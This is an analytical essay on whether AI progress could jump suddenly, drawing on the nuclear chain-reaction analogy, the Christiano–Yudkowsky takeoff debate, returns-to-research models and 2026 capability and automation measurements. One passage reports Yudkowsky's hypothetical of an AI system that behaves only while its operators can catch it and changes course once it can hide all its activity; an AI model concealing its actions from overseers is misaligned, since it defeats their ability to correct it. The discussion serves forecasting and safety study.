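Physicists had known since the start of the century that atomic nuclei hold enormous energy, but had no practical way to release it. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Experimenters bombarded atoms with particles, most of which missed, so they used more energy than they got out. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech in London and soon thought of a way around the problem. If a neutron could split a nucleus that then released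 two neutrons, each of those could split another, and the process would keep itself going. He applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know of an element that would behave this way.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons turned uranium into much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting, a process they called fission. Early in 1939 several laboratories found that fission also releases neutrons, as Szilard's idea required. A team under Enrico Fermi started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945.

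The threshold works as follows. Each fission frees two or three neutrons. Some escape, others disappear into nuclei that don't split, and the rest cause new fissions. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After n generations, N fissions have become

N × k^n

The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is called k. A burst of 1,000 fissions dies out within 10,000 generations if k is 0.999, but grows to about 22 million in that time if k is 1.001. More uranium, or a tighter arrangement of it, raises k because fewer neutrons escape. The critical mass is the amount needed to bring k to 1. Fermi's team built the reactor layer by layer, so k rose gradually, but the reaction changed from dying away to sustaining itself as k passed 1.

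AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram. A rough calculation shows where such a number comes from. If explosives went from half the power of TNT to twice its power in a thousand years, they doubled in power every 500 years. The first nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful per kilogram as TNT, which is another eleven doublings, or some 5,600 years. AI Impacts used slightly different data, and its other ways of drawing the trend still gave jumps of more than 3,000 years.

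Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, thinks the critical mass explains only a tiny part of this jump. People had known about fission for less than seven years when the first bomb exploded. Even if weapons had improved gradually over that time, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The main cause was that a kilogram of uranium can release about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, and Grace knew of no energy source in between.

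*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015), written a month later, gave the threshold a larger role. The first jet cars to beat ordinary cars were only slightly faster, and the first nuclear weapons might likewise have used their fuel so inefficiently that they barely beat TNT. Grace argued that the critical mass ruled this out, since a bomb either sustains a chain reaction or doesn't go off. A commenter objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the force of only about ten tons of TNT. Another reader replied that this weapon was still very powerful for its weight, despite its small total force.

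Advocates of an intelligence explosion, including Yudkowsky, have compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor that passes k = 1. Grace points out that this comparison is unrelated to the jump in the explosives record. Someone could accept the reactor comparison and still doubt that AI technology will leap thousands of years ahead of its trend.

The jump also disappears if we measure cost, since as far as AI Impacts could tell, the first nuclear weapons were no cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive power. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

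An analyst with only the explosives record could not have foreseen any of this. A physicist in 1933 could have estimated the size of the jump from the energy in a nucleus, but had no good reason to expect it in any particular decade. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible until a few years before their use. By 1939, those who followed the fission experiments knew of a mechanism and could see that a bomb might be only years away if a government paid for it. So the useful evidence came from laboratory work on fission, and only specialists could interpret it.

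### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth progress

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two then debated it. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript that November (MIRI 2021). The two mainly disagreed about whether AI would transform the world in stages that people could see coming.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build it first. He therefore expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, and AI that changes the economy considerably to come before AI that could take it over.

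A threshold doesn't necessarily defeat this argument. AI Impacts' 2018 essay *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI with roughly human-level general ability) gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets go faster than 500 metres a second, when existing guns manage 100. Manufacturers can charge up to a hundred times more for the better gun, so they can profit from building it early, even at nearly a hundred times the cost. Bullet speed then jumps, but usefulness per dollar barely changes. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this account, since their power per kilogram jumped but their power per dollar didn't.

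One reader objected that the gun example depends on development costs using up almost the whole gain, when the manufacturer and the buyer might each keep a large share. Costs would rise that far only if manufacturers saw the threshold coming and had time to compete for it, and nobody was competing to develop nuclear weapons before 1939.

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful AI will have precursors, but doubts that their effects will be proportionate. An hour before the Chicago reactor became critical, the uranium pile was almost critical but useless as a power source. Likewise, he says, nobody built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. His more worrying example is an AI system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to behave, because they would catch it. That reason disappears once it can hide everything,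 so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, yet they have made no partial progress towards spaceflight. Natural selection made a modest change to an ape brain, and the result could learn nuclear physics, which none of our ancestors had needed. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do physics or build spacecraft, so we shouldn't expect it to have produced a half-competent version first. AI companies are looking for useful abilities and will sell the half-competent version. Yudkowsky answers that this explains why AI might differ from evolution, but doesn't show that useful intermediate systems exist for the companies to find.

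Historical examples support both sides. Fermi's reactor produced about half a watt on its first run, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane was useless for transport, so a technology can cross a threshold years before it changes the world. But no weak nuclear bomb preceded the one dropped on Hiroshima. Christiano's argument is strongest when many people are already working on a known route to a goal, and much weaker if one small group finds a far better method that the others have missed.

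### The four-year test

Christiano predicted that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one year, which gives a way to test the two views against each other. He has put the chance that the one-year doubling comes first at about 30%. Past growth would pass a version of this test scaled to each era. In his list of doublings since the year 0, none took less than a third as long as the one before.

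Yudkowsky expects AI to fail the test because he thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep it from showing up much in economic statistics. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent system kills everyone. He noted that the world in 2021 had advanced vaccine design but still spent most of its time waiting for approval and production. If he is right, people who watch world output for a warning will not get one, even if AI itself improves in measurable steps.

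*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a similar doubt, that it is hard to draw a plausible path on which AI noticeably raises world output long before it becomes superintelligent. A commenter replied with a simple model. Suppose AI can do everything people do, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, because the total rises from 2 to 4. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was only 1/81, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years. This is just short of doubling, and a little growth in human output would make up the difference.

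The result changes if AI output grows tenfold a year. The first one-year doubling then starts when AI output is an eighth of human output, and the economy has grown by only about 12% in the previous four years. Growth in each version follows a single rule throughout. So if the test failed, we could conclude that there was little warning in economic growth, but not that AI progress was discontinuous.

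### What AI Impacts concluded about AI

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for a large jump around the arrival of AGI and found none convincing. It judged that such jumps are very rare in technology generally and saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception, though it called the question open.

One argument for a sudden jump is that once a single AGI system exists, its owners can copy it thousands of times, abruptly increasing the amount of intelligence in the world. AI Impacts answers that all software can be copied this way. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto many computers, but on each computer it replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so people adopt it gradually. Copying can make an existing jump larger but can't create one. Another argument is that AI becomes far more valuable as soon as it overtakes people. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and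 work consists of many tasks, so machines would overtake people at different times depending on the person and the task.

AI Impacts has a weaker answer to the argument for an intelligence explosion. It says that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. A reader objected that most loops have small effects because most things do, and that people worry about this loop because intelligence is so powerful. Grace replied that a loop can be real and still slow, since people have long used better ideas and tools to produce more of them at a pace that society could handle. Her example shows that an explosion isn't automatic, but it leaves open how fast the loop would run with machines doing the research.

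The low base rate is also out of date, since the essay cites only about five verified jumps of more than ten years and the later count has 20 robust ones. Grace wrote in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. A trend that looks smooth from year to year can also hide big steps by single research teams, especially if they keep their intermediate results secret.

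Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, rejects this approach entirely. He thinks the way to predict what the first nuclear weapon would do was to calculate it from the physics, and that the record of steam engines and telescopes was irrelevant. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that nuclear weapons were a special case, but his reason was that they used entirely new physics, which was grounds to expect a jump before anyone tested one. He saw nothing comparable in AI. That seems a fair reason to start from a low probability of a jump in AI, although Rutherford could have made the same argument about atomic power in 1933.

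## How self-improvement turns steady progress into an explosion

Unlike Szilard's chain reaction, which was still only an idea in 1934, the loop in which AI improves AI is already running to some extent. Better software lets a company run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, on the computers it already owns, and those researchers improve the software again. But the loop won't necessarily speed up, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

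In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses this as a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort / difficulty

Bostrom calls the effort, weighted by its quality, "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". While people do the research, the effort depends on their number and ability. After the point he calls the crossover, the AI system contributes most of the effort itself, so effort grows with the system's intelligence. If difficulty then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount every month. If difficulty falls, growth is faster than exponential.

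The formula is hard to apply because nobody has a good unit for intelligence or difficulty. Later models mostly use research effort and software efficiency, which people can at least roughly measure.

### Returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A fixed stock of computers can at first run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only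 three papers, research has still become harder, yet the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. Economists describe this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If S is software efficiency and E is all the research effort so far, then in suitable units

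S = E^r

To double S, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort per month is proportional to S, so there are also twice as many researchers to do the work. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go as follows.

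| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months, just as infinitely many fit before the date when the hyperbola for world output reaches infinity. Real limits end any such series. There is presumably a most efficient program for any given computer, and as software approaches it, r falls below 1 and eventually to 0. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes growth would actually become infinite. Their proponents only claim that the curve could fit well over a large range of abilities before something stops the growth.

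Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months.

Two people can agree that ideas are getting harder to find and still disagree about an explosion, because whether the threshold is crossed depends on how fast they get harder to find. With r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last but adds twice as much efficiency, so the work per unit of efficiency gained falls. In Bostrom's formula, this counts as falling difficulty.

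### Estimating r from past research

We can estimate r while people still do the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort in a field grows by 10% a year and software efficiency by 15%, r is about 1.5. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, mostly from the research group Epoch.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
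| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from limited data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They rely most on image recognition, where the range is 0.8 to 2.4. They roughly calculated the last figure themselves by comparing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. They advise readers to be especially cautious about it.

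Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates. Some improvements, such as methods that let a trained model work faster, multiply the gains from better training, and these might double r. New abilities might double it again, since most of the studies only measure how efficiently a program does something it could already do. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and it would stay fixed in a purely software-driven explosion, so they reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2.

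So the threshold falls in the middle of their final range, which rests on adjustments that are mostly judgment. The data have other weaknesses. Epoch used the number of researchers in a field to estimate research effort, although their average quality may have changed. The image recognition study also measured how much computing power it took to train a system, while the loop depends on how much it takes to run one.

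Later estimates are similar. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also give a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Chan and colleagues rely on a study of three areas of AI research whose central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as today within about 18 months of full automation. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the Chan article, and the studies use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

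All these estimates come from periods of roughly steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside such periods as something economists still have to measure. Full automation would end the steady growth, because the number of researchers would multiply while other inputs hardly changed. The Lucas critique applies here too, because r describes how human researchers did with growing computing power and might be quite different for machines whose computing power isn't growing.

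### Software, chips and factories

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build more factories, which make more chips. Davidson et al. expect companies to automate the loops in that order, because software research is entirely digital and AI companies already have data on how they do that research.

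*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), by the same researchers, estimates how likely each loop is to accelerate by itself. The researchers call the paper a rough note, and it leaves out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow the process.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main delay** | About three months to train a new model | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | Years to build factories |
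| **r** | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | Comfortably above 1, perhaps 4 | Above 1 |
| **Chance of accelerating by itself** | About 50% | About 65% | About 80% |
| **Possible gain before physical limits** | 10-trillion-fold | A further million-fold | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

The high figure for chip technology comes from a long record in which computing per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. The argument for chip production is that if robots can build everything that robots need, doubling the number of robots doubles their output. If they also improve their own design, output more than doubles.

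The gains in the last row are in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware. The gains in ability are much less dramatic. Each recent generation of GPT models has taken about a thousand times as much effective compute as the one before, so Davidson and colleagues equate the software gain with only about four generations.

When several loops run together, their r values add, because total AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by the amount of hardware. If software rises as E^0.6 and hardware as E^0.7, the product rises as E^1.3, so the two loops accelerate together though each would fade by itself. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance of acceleration when AI automates software and chip technology, and 90% when it automates chip production as well. They add that the loops could all be weak for the same reason, for instance if research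 depends less on intelligence than people think.

The case for acceleration is therefore strongest for the slowest feedback loop, which requires new factories. An explosion that depended on this loop would take years and would be easy to notice. An explosion in software alone could happen inside one company within months, but even its proponents put the probability at only about 50%.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts these loops into a model of the whole economy. The model uses a standard assumption from growth economics, that research gets harder over time, so growth eventually fades unless the amount of research keeps rising. It also links the research sectors, so that better software makes chip research more productive and better chips help software research. Higher output pays for more research, which creates an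 economic loop. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the technological and economic loops together are stronger than the drag from diminishing returns.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also includes a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, output reaches infinity within six years. This suggests that an explosion doesn't require robots to take over most of the economy first. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it doesn't forecast an explosion within six years of today. The paper leaves to future work an empirical estimate, with economic feedback included, of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

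*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold, using a number like k in a nuclear reactor to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is below 1, the effect of an improvement weakens from one development cycle to the next. In this model, companies that share their improvements can push the whole field past the threshold even if no single company would pass it alone. The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of AI ability, so a test of a model's abilities won't show whether the loop has become self-sustaining.

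### Experiments need computers

Limited computing power is probably the biggest obstacle to a software explosion. Researchers find better algorithms largely by testing them, and each test uses computing power. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same computers, most of the researchers would be waiting to run their tests. Past growth in hardware may also have made discoveries easier, because each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms that only work at the new scale. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at the old scale.

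Eth and Davidson have several replies. More efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same machines. Researchers can also try ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large automated workforce could check every experiment for mistakes beforehand and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. It could also concentrate on research that needs less computing power, such as finding better ways to prompt a finished model.

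These replies are plausible, but they don't settle how much the obstacle matters. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments remain informative, computing power is much less of an obstacle. Nobody outside the AI companies can tell which case is closer to the truth, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report the relevant figures, including how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

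Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is partly true of AI research as well, because a system can test whether a change makes training faster. Feedback in biology is much slower because someone has to run the experiment in a laboratory. The loop might therefore run fast in AI research while AI abilities in other fields lag behind.

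### Training takes months

Even with enough computers, a company needs about three months to train a leading model. If each generation of AI has to wait for the next one to finish training, the cycle can't repeat more than about four times a year. Ord shows that progress then can't reach infinity at a finite date, however much each generation improves, because the time between generations would have to shrink quickly towards zero. But growth can still be faster than exponential while staying finite at every date, a possibility Ord thinks earlier models have neglected.

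The difference may matter little in practice. In the case with r = 2, where the first doubling takes six months, the continuous formula reaches infinity after about 20 months. Suppose instead that improvements take effect only every three months, when a new model is ready, and that the workforce stays the same in between. Software is then 28 times as efficient as at the start after 21 months, and about 9,000 times as efficient after 30. The delay removes the infinity but postpones the explosion by less than a year. The delay would matter more if r were only slightly above 1.

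Training could also get shorter. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company that becomes 30 times as efficient at training could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Companies can also improve a model after its main training, and those improvements take much less time. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they call the question open. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise treats the length of the development cycle as the limit when research is very fast, and adds that growing difficulty can end the acceleration later.

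### More researchers and better ones

Another obstacle is work that AI can't do. If people still have to do a tenth of the research, and the other nine-tenths become instantaneous, the whole process can be at most ten times as fast. It can speed up further only if AI takes over part of the remaining tenth. In the model of linked research sectors, bottlenecks like this don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough. That condition is demanding because the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks these will be or how much they would hold back progress.

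Even full automation of AI research may not produce an explosion if the models that predict one count researchers without accounting for their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model absurdly implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, which is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Greater efficiency is like having more automated researchers, but it doesn't give them ideas that none of them could have had.

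Ord points out that the same models measure efficiency, so they describe a "labour explosion" and leave out any rise in intelligence. He thinks they may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. That seems right if the first fully automated researchers are already as good as the best people. If they are more like the students, we can infer little about the speed of research from the growth in their number, and we would need to measure how fast they gain new abilities.

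### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that there is not enough support for the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt that growth would last long enough to reach that level.

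One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The standard example is the computer chip. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also expects physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms, and bottlenecks, because a process can't go faster than its slowest essential part. His remaining reason is that more computing power brings disappointing gains in performance. In chess and weather forecasting, for instance, computing power grew exponentially while the results improved by roughly constant steps.

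The chip example is weaker than it looks, because it shows that research can get much harder without bringing r anywhere near 1. The 18-fold increase in effort was a little more than four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times in the same period, so r was nearly 5. People did the research, so there was no feedback loop. If chips had done it themselves, their workforce would have grown about a millionfold when the work needed only 18 times as many researchers.

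Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. The r models avoid it by measuring efficiency by the number of copies that can be run, which doubles when software becomes twice as efficient. But a million copies of a system are not a system a million times as intelligent, and nobody has shown how intelligence would grow as the copies work. Eth and Davidson can reply to the worry about physical limits that there is no particular reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since people are presumably only the first animals intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent ones possible. This leaves room for further progress but doesn't show how fast it would be.

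Thorstad also criticizes existing arguments for an explosion, including Bostrom's. Bostrom describes several ways a system near human level could be easy to improve. Researchers might find one missing insight, or a new program might be able to run on a large number of existing computers. Thorstad objects that such cases make rapid growth plausible for a while but give no reason to expect it to continue.

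This is a good objection to unlimited growth. It is weaker against the more modest claim that automated research could compress several years of AI progress into one. That would only require r to stay above 1 for a limited time or, if r is lower, a large enough initial boost from automation. Even an explosion of that size could be dangerous, because people would have to solve the same safety problems in a fraction of the time.

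### One rule, and still a surprise

A model that includes both human and automated researchers shows how such an explosion would look from outside. Suppose human research effort doubles every year and r = 2, so software efficiency has long been doubling every six months. AI also contributes effort in proportion to the efficiency of its software, on a fixed stock of computers, and at the start this is 1% of the total. So new effort per year is

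H + c·S

where H is human effort, S is software efficiency and c is a constant. Nothing else changes, and S = E^2 throughout. Solving the equation gives the following history.

| Year | AI's share of new research effort | Software efficiency compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | About the same |
| 3 | 8% | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 32% | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 62% | 2.5 times |
| 7 | 98% | 47 times |

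The formula reaches infinity about two months after the end of year seven, so real growth would have to fall below the formula's curve before then. The numbers are only illustrative, and r = 2 is at the top of Eth and Davidson's range. The same equations hold in every year, so the growth is continuous by Christiano's definition, and its cause is present from the beginning.

A forecaster who only extended the efficiency curve would still be badly surprised. For the first five years the curve stays within 50% of the old trend, a gap that is easy to mistake for measurement error when software doubles every six months. AI Impacts' way of measuring jumps wouldn't help much either, because it only counts jumps of ten years or more. A 47-fold lead is about five and a half doublings, or less than three years of progress at the old rate.

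Someone who also measured AI's share of the research would see it grow from 1% to 8% in three years, when there was almost no warning in the efficiency figures. They would still need an estimate of r to know whether the software loop could sustain itself. AI's share could rise just as quickly because companies were buying more computers, and with r below 1 the loop would still fade once the purchases stopped.

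## What AI measurements to late 2026 show

A feedback loop in AI research could run for years before it visibly changed the trend in AI ability, so it makes sense to measure both that trend and how much of the research AI does. As of late 2026, Epoch and METR supply most of the measurements of ability, but nearly everything outsiders know about AI's share of the research comes from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves.

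### How to test for a kink

A kink is a change in the slope of a trend. To look for one, an analyst plots the data on a scale that makes the earlier growth pattern a straight line. For steady doubling, this is a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same vertical distance. The analyst then fits one straight line to all the data, fits two lines that meet at some date, and compares the errors.

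Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the analyst can choose an extra slope and the date of the break. To be evidence of a break, the improvement must therefore be larger than chance would produce in data that follow a single line, and that threshold rises if the analyst tries many dates. A better test is to fit both versions to the early data and see which forecasts the later data better, as Jones and colleagues did with productivity.

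A kink in a trend can also come from a change in the tests or in the mix of things being added together. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic's share rose, the total's growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth had.

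For example, suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their total revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Total revenue really is growing faster, but an analyst would be wrong to look for a new cause in the year when the curve bends.

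### Two measures of ability

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so analysts can compare models that didn't all take the same tests. Using data to December 2025, Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

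Later scores support this kink. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. At the old rate the best score would have reached about 159, and at the new rate about 166. Nine of those thirteen months came after the end of the data that Epoch had used. There is no clear second kink in these scores, since the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was only slightly faster than the rate since 2024. (The points have no natural unit, so "90% faster" holds only on Epoch's scale.)

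METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates for several models, and the last column below gives the doubling time between models, calculated from those estimates.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the previous row |
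|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It also cites the Epoch index as a second measure that sped up in early 2024.

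A forecaster in December 2024 who extended the pace of progress from GPT-4 to o1 would have expected a time horizon of about three hours in February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was four times that, which put progress ahead of the old trend. An error of about a year is large for anyone planning a safety programme, but far too small to count as a jump by AI Impacts' measure.

The individual estimates are rough. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit above 20 hours, which it attributed to limited data. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the same model rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. Doubling times are so short that even a fourfold error amounts to only about seven months of progress.

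The choice of success rate matters more. At an 80% success rate, the horizon of Opus 4.5 falls to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. But one model doesn't establish a trend, and the UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was also rising quickly, doubling about every four months.

A more serious problem is that METR is running out of sufficiently hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) stated that most of its original tasks take people eight hours or less, that leading models could already complete many of them, and that METR was building longer ones. By May 2026, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. For a model that passes nearly every task, the test gives only a minimum for this length.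 This series therefore could not show whether the doubling time halved again after early 2026 or went back to seven months.

### Whether reasoning models were a new cause

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, developers changed how they trained their models. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers.

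Chan and colleagues cite this work as an example of "novel paradigms in AI". The description has some merit. More computing power used to help mainly during training, but a reasoning model also does better when it can use more computing power on each answer. METR's doubling times also shortened after o1.

The dates fit less well, because Epoch estimates that the break came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI first described the method and eight months before it released o1. That estimate could easily be wrong by several months, but if it is right, something else had already sped up progress. Reasoning models are also still large language models, built by the same companies on the same kind of hardware.

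A new training method probably made progress faster without causing a large jump in level. If so, this one change was enough to put progress a year ahead of its old trend within 14 months, and nobody could have estimated that from 2023 scores. People who now extend the faster trend assume either that reinforcement learning will keep producing gains at the same rate or that developers will find something to replace it.

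Most ability tests also use problems with checkable answers, since testers need to mark them, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems. Scores may therefore rise faster than ability in work where judging an answer requires a person or a long wait.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic rates its research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", AI agents do large parts of a task under close human direction, and people still make the decisions. At the fifth, AI "leads" and people supervise less closely. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), over 90% of the work was at the fourth level or above, and Anthropic's system Claude led 26% of it in August 2026. Claude was not fully autonomous in any kind of work that Anthropic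 measured.

Accounts differ about when the rise to 26% began. Pistillo and colleagues put the share at less than 1% in February 2026, while Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March. Both cite the same post by Anthropic. The figures are compatible if the share was just under 1% in February and reached 1% in March. In either case, it grew more than 25-fold in about half a year.

That growth can't continue for long, because a share can't exceed 100%. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes the figure hard to check. The share could also rise partly because agents take on many small jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do.

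Anthropic reported that AI wrote a few per cent of the code the company adopted in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 and over 90% by November. Code is only one part of research, though. Somebody still has to choose the question, decide which experiment would answer it and judge the result.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built what it called an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. According to the news site Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve, although the researchers may need days.

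Pistillo and colleagues write that by November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human effort. This measures how much work the agents do, so we can't infer that research goes 6.7 times as fast.

Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person to respond, according to Anthropic. Without those waits, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time. As AI does more of the other work, each human decision holds up more of it, so competing companies have a growing reason to hand the decisions to AI too.

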